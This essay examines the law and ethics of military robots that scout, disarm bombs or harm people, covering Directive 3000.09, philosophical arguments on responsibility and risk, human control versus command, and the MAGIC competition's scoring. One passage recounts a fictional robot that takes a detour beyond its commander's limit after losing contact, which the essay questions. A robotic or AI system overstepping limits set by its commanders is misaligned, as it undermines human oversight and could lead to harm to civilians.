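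Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 countries had supported in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. That vote carried political weight but could not override the convention's consensus rule.

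InfoCom also reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside this framework. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008, which let them go ahead without unanimity. However, those treaties do not bind the major military powers that refused to join, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not legally bind the United States, Russia or Israel.

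### A scouting robot and an armed unit

Suppose an unarmed US robot searches a street ahead of the infantry. Its software labels a person "hostile" and sends the label to a separate armed unit, which fires.

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so the scouting robot, considered on its own, is exempt from the directive's senior review and testing requirements. Trump's memorandum does require testing for AI across the national security agencies, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for AI that is reliable within its defined uses. Those rules cover the label, but they don't set an error rate or require a person to check the label.

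What else applies depends on how the armed unit uses the label.

| What happens after the label | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Soldiers decide to fire ordinary rifles | The directive does not apply to the scout or the rifles |
| An operator selects the person as a target for an armed robot | The armed robot is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review |
| An armed robot fires automatically on the label | The combined system probably counts as autonomous and needs senior review |

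In the last arrangement, putting the camera and the gun on separate robots should not exempt them from the review. The label now identifies an individual for attack, which is how the directive defines target selection, and no operator intervenes before the shot. The armed robot depends on the scouting robot's software to select targets, so it makes more sense to treat the two as parts of one weapon system, though a lawyer could argue that the scouting robot is still an unarmed platform.

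Soldiers might create such a system by linking the two robots with a software update after both had entered service. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon so that it operates outside the exemption. A unit that had permission to use the armed robot with an operator would therefore need new approval to let it fire based on the scout's labels.

The law of war applies in all three cases because people planned or decided on an attack. When few people in a street are hostile, even a good detector may be wrong about most of the people it labels "hostile". A commander who knew this could hardly claim that the label removed all reasonable doubt, and one who did not know should have asked how reliable the label was.

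The armed unit would be in a stronger position if the scout also sent a clear picture of the person firing at soldiers. The unit would still have to watch for changes, because someone who was fighting when the robot labelled them may have dropped their weapon two minutes later, and a red dot on a map would not show that. If the soldiers can see the person, they have to act on what they see, regardless of the label.

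These rules hardly apply to the opposite mistake, in which the scout labels an attacker as a civilian. The armed unit then does not fire, so nobody needs to verify a target or exercise judgment over the use of force. Soldiers may walk into an ambush as a result. The army has an interest in preventing that, but neither Directive 3000.09 nor the duty to verify targets requires the robot to find every threat.

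## The ethical argument over sending robots in before people

An army that sends a robot into a street ahead of its soldiers may permit it to scout and label what it finds, to disarm a device, or to harm a person. A good argument for one of these permissions may have little bearing on the others, but people on both sides of the ethical debate often argue about "military robots" without distinguishing them.

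In *Pandora's Box* (2010), Shay, a US Army lieutenant colonel then studying at the Naval War College, wanted remote-controlled robots to keep scouting and dealing with bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but urged commanders not to arm them. Shay counted a robot as lethally armed only if it carried something designed to kill, which excludes a bomb-disposal robot even though it can kill somebody by accident.

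Engineers can cross that line without building a new robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow noted in *Killer robots* (2007) that the US Army intended to send an armed version of a bomb-disposal robot to Iraq. One such machine, SWORDS, was a gun mounted on an existing robot. Shay recounts that three went to Iraq in June 2007 and that the Army halted the test before any of them had fired a shot.

MAGIC's organisers also obscured the difference between targeting bombs and targeting people by using "neutralise" for both. On a real street, neutralising a person would probably mean killing or capturing them, whereas disarming a bomb would make everyone nearby safer.

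### The case for sending the robot

The best-known argument comes from a 2010 paper on remotely piloted drones by Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He calls it the principle of unnecessary risk. Applied to a street search, it runs as follows:

1. A commander who orders soldiers to pursue a good goal should not expose them to a lethal risk that the goal does not require.
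2. A robot can search the street as well as soldiers could, without wronging anybody else.
3. The commander should therefore send the robot.

The word "good" in Strawser's first premise limits the argument to just wars. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), which finds the argument convincing, notes this limit.

The second premise is easiest to defend for disarming a bomb. A technician would otherwise have to stand next to the bomb, and a robot's mistake will often destroy only the robot, although an explosion could also hurt people nearby. For scouting, the premise is true only if the robot finds about as many threats as soldiers would. Soldiers who relax because a robot has searched the street may be in more danger from a missed bomb than if they had searched it themselves. If the robot is used to harm people, the premise also requires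 evidence that it will not attack the wrong people more often than soldiers do.

Even where the premise is true, it may not justify autonomy. Hew's *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare* distinguishes autonomy from distance. SWORDS and the Reaper drone were both remote-controlled, but SWORDS worked tens to hundreds of metres from its operator and the Reaper thousands of kilometres away. Strawser's principle mainly supports keeping the operator at a distance. A technician who drives a robot up to a bomb by remote control is already clear of the blast, so making the robot autonomous does not protect the technician further.

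Autonomy protects soldiers when remote control leaves the operator exposed, as it often did in 2010. Shay explains that concrete and steel weakened the radio signal so much that an operator in a city had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. The operator had to watch both the screen and the street, and a robot that needed less attention would have let them look out for attackers. This argument for autonomy is weaker for Ukrainian robots whose pilots sit miles away.

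MAGIC's sponsors argued for autonomous robots on the grounds of soldiers' safety. In Army Guide's *International Challenge To Develop Military Robots*, Greg Combet, the Australian minister who announced the competition, says that the ultimate aim is to make operations "much safer for our military personnel". He argues that engineers should build robots to take over scouting in towns because the work is dangerous for soldiers and fully autonomous robots could fill a gap left by the remote-controlled ones already in use.

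The same announcement requires the robots to neutralise threats. Combet's premises justify using robots to scout and probably to disarm bombs, but not to harm anyone. If the soldiers wait outside until the robots have finished, a hostile person inside is not an immediate danger to them. The robot can report that person's position and keep watching.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, offers a reason to let robots use force:

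1. Soldiers who are unsure who somebody is may shoot because waiting could get them killed.
2. An army can lose a robot without losing a life, so a commander can order it to hold its fire until the identification is more certain.
3. Robots could therefore shoot fewer people by mistake.

He adds that future robots may have better sensors than people and need not have emotions such as fear. But the second premise shows only that commanders could order a robot to wait. They might not do so if the robot were expensive or soldiers were sheltering behind it. The premise also applies to a remote-controlled robot whose operator is safe elsewhere, so it is again mostly an argument for keeping people at a distance.

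Arkin's argument is strongest for scouting, because an expendable robot can go close enough to get a clear picture of a person before anyone decides what to do. Michigan's robots did this at MAGIC.

Arkin uses a definition of lethal autonomy that covers attacks in which no human starts or confirms either the choice of target or the attack, so it excludes a robot that labels somebody hostile and then waits for approval. Shay pointed out in 2010 that Arkin's work on software to make robots obey the law of war was still theoretical.

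Shay thought armed robots would make identification worse. Their cameras had lower resolution and a narrower view than the human eye, and their operators might be distracted by danger to themselves. Arkin was writing about future machines, so he and Shay could both be right.

Shay cites a 2006 military survey of 1,320 US soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only about 40% agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10% reported mistreating them or damaging their property. She takes this as a reason not to give troops a weapon that distances them from the harm they do. Someone persuaded by Arkin could instead take it as a reason to rely less on troops. The survey cannot settle the disagreement because it has no comparable results for robots.

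### Who answers for a wrong label

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a person did this, it would be a war crime. According to *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016), Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the attack.

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The designers built the aircraft to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the aircraft's choice. The aircraft cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow also assumes that fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that armies should not use weapons likely to cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

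Simpson and Müller reply with his own comparison to child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are responsible because they gave a weapon to someone without the judgement to use it. A commander who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people make a chain of decisions before any such weapon reaches the battlefield.

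Simpson and Müller also compare robots to bridges. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability a system ought to achieve its tolerance level.

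They accept that some deaths caused by robots could be like the flood, with nobody to blame. A robot might attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, for example, if that was the best achievable rate and met their other conditions. Unlike Sparrow, they do not think a death without a culprit shows that using the system was wrong, because people already use drugs, dams and bridges that will occasionally kill somebody through nobody's fault.

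The comparison with bridges is persuasive for a bomb detector. Michigan's engineers chose the shapes and colours that their software would accept, so they were not in the position of the designers Sparrow describes. They would have been at fault if they had set the range too narrowly, and a commander would have been at fault for using the detector to look for bombs it was not designed to find.

Labels on people are harder to assess, because one mistake is weak evidence about the system. Simpson and Müller make this point about mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is worse than it should be; that takes a count of side effects across many patients. Similarly, an army can tell whether its labelling software is reliable enough only if it records the mistakes. If it never finds out whom it killed, it cannot distinguish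 bad luck from negligence.

Dividing the work between a scouting robot and an armed unit also spreads responsibility among several people, each of whom has an excuse. The soldier who fired can blame the robot's label, the engineer can say the software only made a suggestion, and the commander can point out that a person approved the shot. This is a more realistic worry about machine identification than Sparrow's aircraft, and it arises even though a person decided to fire.

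### Human judgement and respect

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, disagrees with Arkin that machines can distinguish civilians from fighters well enough to reduce the danger to civilians. His objection applies to scouting as much as to shooting, because software that cannot tell civilians from fighters will mislabel civilians whether or not it controls a gun. The objection is weaker for bomb detectors, which do not have to judge a person's legal status or intentions.

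Simpson and Müller reply that some targets are easy to distinguish. In 2016 they thought it feasible that within a decade robots would accurately tell armoured vehicles and artillery from unarmoured vehicles, and they gave the border of eastern Ukraine as a place to use them. Ten years later, drones in Ukraine can recognise some vehicles, but inflatable decoys and cluttered streets still confuse them. Even if the prediction had been entirely right, it would not show that a machine can identify a hostile person in ordinary clothes.

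The philosopher Peter Asaro's objection would apply even to software that never made a mistake. He argues that the public has a moral expectation that humans will have meaningful control over weapons, and that the law of war should respect it. He also suspects that human dignity requires a person, not a robot, to do the killing in war.

One difficulty is that public expectations change. Simpson and Müller discuss a related argument, based on Thomas Nagel's idea that someone who uses violence must treat the victim as a person and not merely as part of a situation. They reply that what counts as respectful depends partly on convention, and that people may get used to robots as they did to self-checkouts. Artillery is their better example, because gunners kill people they never see, yet few now think this especially disrespectful.

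But with artillery, a person has normally judged that something at that spot is worth attacking. If software makes that judgement, the comparison no longer answers Asaro's objection. The objection therefore covers labelling people as well as harming them, at least when the label largely determines who dies. It does not obviously apply to disarming a device. It also does not rule out using a robot to draw somebody's attention to a possible threat, provided that person then looks properly.

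### War without risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may injure one another only while they "stand in a relationship of mutual risk". By this argument, an army that fights entirely through robots loses the usual permission to kill enemy soldiers, because it puts none of its own people at risk.

Michael Walzer made a similar claim about NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo: "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." Jeff McMahan quotes him in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2013), and finds it surprising that anybody objects to removing the risk to soldiers who are fighting justly. He is concerned instead that the same weapons make war safer for aggressors, and may weaken the deterrence that keeps them from attacking.

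Armies have been moving away from mutual risk for a long time. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies, and concludes that they are essentially no different from weapons people already accept. Kahn could answer that those weapons were objectionable too. But an enemy who cannot harm the robot's operator may still be about to kill civilians or other soldiers, and protecting them is a reason to use force even when the operator is safe.

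*Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* (2012), a reply to Strawser, takes the imbalance more seriously. It argues that if one side becomes safe enough, it may no longer be justified in going to war and may be limited to some kind of policing. Police normally try to arrest a dangerous person and use lethal force only if they must. Under those rules, a robot's "hostile" label would justify investigating or warning someone, but seldom killing them.

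None of this counts against disarming a bomb from a safe distance, because nobody on the other side can complain about facing an opponent who runs no risk. It hardly applies to scouting for infantry either, since the soldiers will follow the robots in. Shay makes a more practical objection to armed robots in a counterinsurgency. If an army is unwilling to risk its own soldiers, local people may conclude that it does not care much about their security and stop cooperating with it.

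### When the risk moves to civilians

Using a robot can protect soldiers but endanger civilians if it attacks people whom soldiers would have recognised as harmless. Shay thinks it is wrong to protect soldiers this way. Simpson and Müller agree, and use a public safety example to work out when using a robot would be acceptable. In the example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, and a government can choose between several policies.

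| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject Policy F because, although it causes fewer deaths than E, it makes one million people five times less safe than before for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is unequal, but it makes everybody safer than they would be under no change. Policy H is fairer than G and causes the same number of deaths, so a government should choose H if it can.

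They think robots could resemble policy G. Soldiers on the side using robots would face almost no risk, while the enemy country's civilians would still face some. That would be acceptable if the civilians were safer than they would be with an all-human army and if the robots were as safe for them as technology allowed. Policy H isn't available because the soldiers have left the battlefield and the civilians can't leave.

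This is the most useful test in the debate because someone could, at least in principle, measure whether a robot passes it. But software can make civilians safer on average while putting some of them in more danger. Suppose 10,000 civilians live in an area where an all-human force would kill ten of them by mistake, or 1 in 1,000. Robots would kill six, and five of those would be among the 1,000 people who carry long tools to work, because the software confuses the tools with rifles. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but these workers' risk would rise fivefold, to 1 in 200.

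The comparison also depends on how often the army attacks. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each raid but made raids so easy that the army carried out three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller call it a serious objection that such weapons might make it too easy to go to war, but their two conditions do not address it.

An all-human army may be the wrong baseline for judging an autonomous robot. Where a person could steer the robot and check its camera, the army should also compare it with remote control. Otherwise, the army might justify identifying threats less accurately than a remote operator would, on the grounds that frightened soldiers would have done even worse.

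Designers who make a scouting robot's software more cautious about identifying people as hostile will generally make civilians safer but put the soldiers behind the robot in more danger. Choosing how cautious to make the software is therefore an ethical decision about whose lives to put in danger, even if the robot is unarmed.

### Whether human approval is enough

A common compromise is to let the machine label people but require a person to approve any use of force. The approver can refuse an attack for reasons a labelling program may miss, such as a child walking into view or the target dropping his weapon. The compromise also partly meets Asaro's objection, since a human decides whether somebody dies.

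Human approval does less to address the other objections. Holding the approver responsible is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to discover that the label was wrong, and the evidence on human checking suggests that people often miss such mistakes. Sharkey's worry about identification remains unless the approver has better information than the machine. Approval does not affect Kahn's objection, because approving a shot from a control tent is no more dangerous for the approver than letting the robot fire on its own.

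The software also determines which people the operator considers attacking. Suppose a farmer's tools set off a false alarm on ten different days. If the operator wrongly approves an attack on 5% of false alarms, and each decision is independent, there is a 40% chance that the operator will approve at least one attack on the farmer. A neighbour who carries nothing suspicious may never be flagged. Even if the operator is careful every time, the farmer is in far more danger because the software flags him more often.

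Van Diggelen and colleagues think designers of unarmed systems have to consider human control too, because software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force.

Approval is a better safeguard when the approver has to identify the person from independent evidence, such as a second camera view. A less thorough check may be enough for a bomb, because there is often time to look again and a false alarm usually means a wasted trip by a bomb disruptor.

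### Control or command

Critics of autonomous weapons usually call what they want to preserve "meaningful human control." Hepworth and colleagues list four features that definitions of the term tend to share: operators have training and clear information, they have the means and time to intervene, the system is predictable and reliable, and someone is accountable for it from design to retirement.

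The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract version with two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot continuously.

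MAGIC illustrates what tracking requires. People avoid bombs because bombs can kill them, but Michigan's software responded to a cylinder of a particular size and colour. At Adelaide, that appearance coincided with danger because the organisers had arranged it. If somebody had left a harmless canister of the same shape and colour in a corridor, the robots would have treated it as a bomb, and the software would no longer have tracked the reason for avoiding bombs. A red jumpsuit similarly stood in for hostile intent.

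The most serious difficulty with the tracking condition is that a detector that responds to danger and one that responds to something merely associated with danger can get identical results in every test, and differ only when the system faces an enemy or enters an unfamiliar town. Engineers can vary the tests to look for such failures, but an army cannot be sure that the condition is met before it uses the system. Tracing is easier to check, since investigators can establish who was in charge and what they knew, but it does not prevent the detector's mistake.

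Van Diggelen and colleagues take a stricter view, in which humans make all the moral decisions and machines only carry them out. A guided torpedo meets this standard because people chose its target before launch. They are less sure about an uncrewed vessel that neutralises any contact it classifies as a threat. They also rule out autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision.

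Taken literally, the proposal would forbid nearly all machine identification of people, because a "hostile" label influences whether the operator fires. A looser reading would allow the label but leave unclear how much influence is too much. This is the proposal's chief weakness for the kind of robot discussed here. It is strictest about the step that armies most want to automate, and it is hard to apply without either relaxing the rule or giving up the automation.

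Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which a commander sets an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. A person would decide what the robot should accomplish and why, and the robot would determine how to do it.

Opponents of close supervision argue that it wastes the speed autonomy is supposed to provide and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command, so a commander could answer for a robot much as they answer for a unit. Hew's call for robots with the "maximum possible autonomy" rests on a similar idea.

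In their fictional example, a ground robot has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the robot to notify him with a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5% to the journey. The robot first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3%, within its limit.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the robot sends a message, but it does not get through. The robot takes the detour anyway because it judges that this fits the commander's purpose. The commander approves the detour partway through.

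Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and it seems sensible for an evacuation, since the soldier needs surgery and waiting beside the tree would not help. But the robot exceeded its limit before it had approval. If the limit had been a ban on firing at anyone whose identity was uncertain, the same reasoning could have led the robot to fire because it had lost contact and calculated that the attack would serve the mission.

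An army could prevent that by making some limits absolute. A robot that had lost contact might be allowed to keep scouting, but it would have to wait before disarming a device and could never harm a person. Even with such limits, a commander who orders a robot to attack only enemy fighters relies on its software to identify them. The robot can follow the order exactly and still kill a civilian whom the software has labelled a fighter.

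A supporter of command could reply that human subordinates misidentify people too, yet armies do not have a general check every target. But an officer who knows a soldier well can often tell when to doubt that soldier's judgement. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust behind mission command does not apply to machines, but they think one-way confidence, earned through testing, may be enough. That is plausible for finding a route to a hospital, where the robot can measure its own progress, but less so for labelling people, where it may never get feedback showing that it was wrong.

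### Is a competition neutral?

The organisers of MAGIC could reasonably say that it was an engineering test. Armies wanted each operator to handle more robots, so somebody needed to find out how much human attention a team of robots required, and judges can measure interaction time. Nobody at Adelaide was in danger. The contest penalised human input, but that did not authorise any army to remove people from decisions about force, and the rules still required an operator to approve neutralisation.

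A test of this kind can also help the sceptics by exposing weaknesses. Michigan's software struggled in the third phase, when hostile people and civilians walked close together, and fewer people would know that without the contest. On this view, measuring how well robots work with little supervision no more encourages people to use them that way than crash-testing a car at high speed encourages people to drive that fast.

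The opposing argument starts from how MAGIC was scored. Its organisers measured how teams divided work between people and robots, but they also rewarded a particular division. Their penalty for human input affected how many identification mistakes were worth accepting.

Simpson and Müller's account of tolerance levels explains why that is a moral choice. They argue that the reliability people should demand of a system depends on what it costs, what it is worth, how bad its failures are and who suffers from them. A scoring formula combines several of these factors. The people in a real town who would suffer from a wrong label had no say in the formula, and the teams spent more than a year designing their robots to score well under it.

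The organisers also hoped armies would use the results. Combet said the top three teams could qualify for further US funding to turn their prototypes into "operational capability". A habit that engineers adopted to win the competition, such as acting on the machine's label unless somebody objects, could therefore have reached soldiers along with the robots.

The stronger argument is that the contest involved a choice about values, though this does not show that the organisers chose badly. They set a severe penalty for killing civilians, and any other scoring would also have involved a choice. With no penalty for human time, a team could have won by having people watch every camera, which would have favoured careful identification but not helped an army short of operators.

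Organisers could make the choice easier to see by publishing operator time, missed threats, false alarms and mislabelled people as separate results, and letting each army decide how to weight them. They could also score the three permissions differently. Teams could still lose points for time spent steering a scout or sending a disruptor to a bomb, but the judges could stop the clock while an operator checked a person whom the robots were about to neutralise, so that a team would gain nothing by skipping that check.
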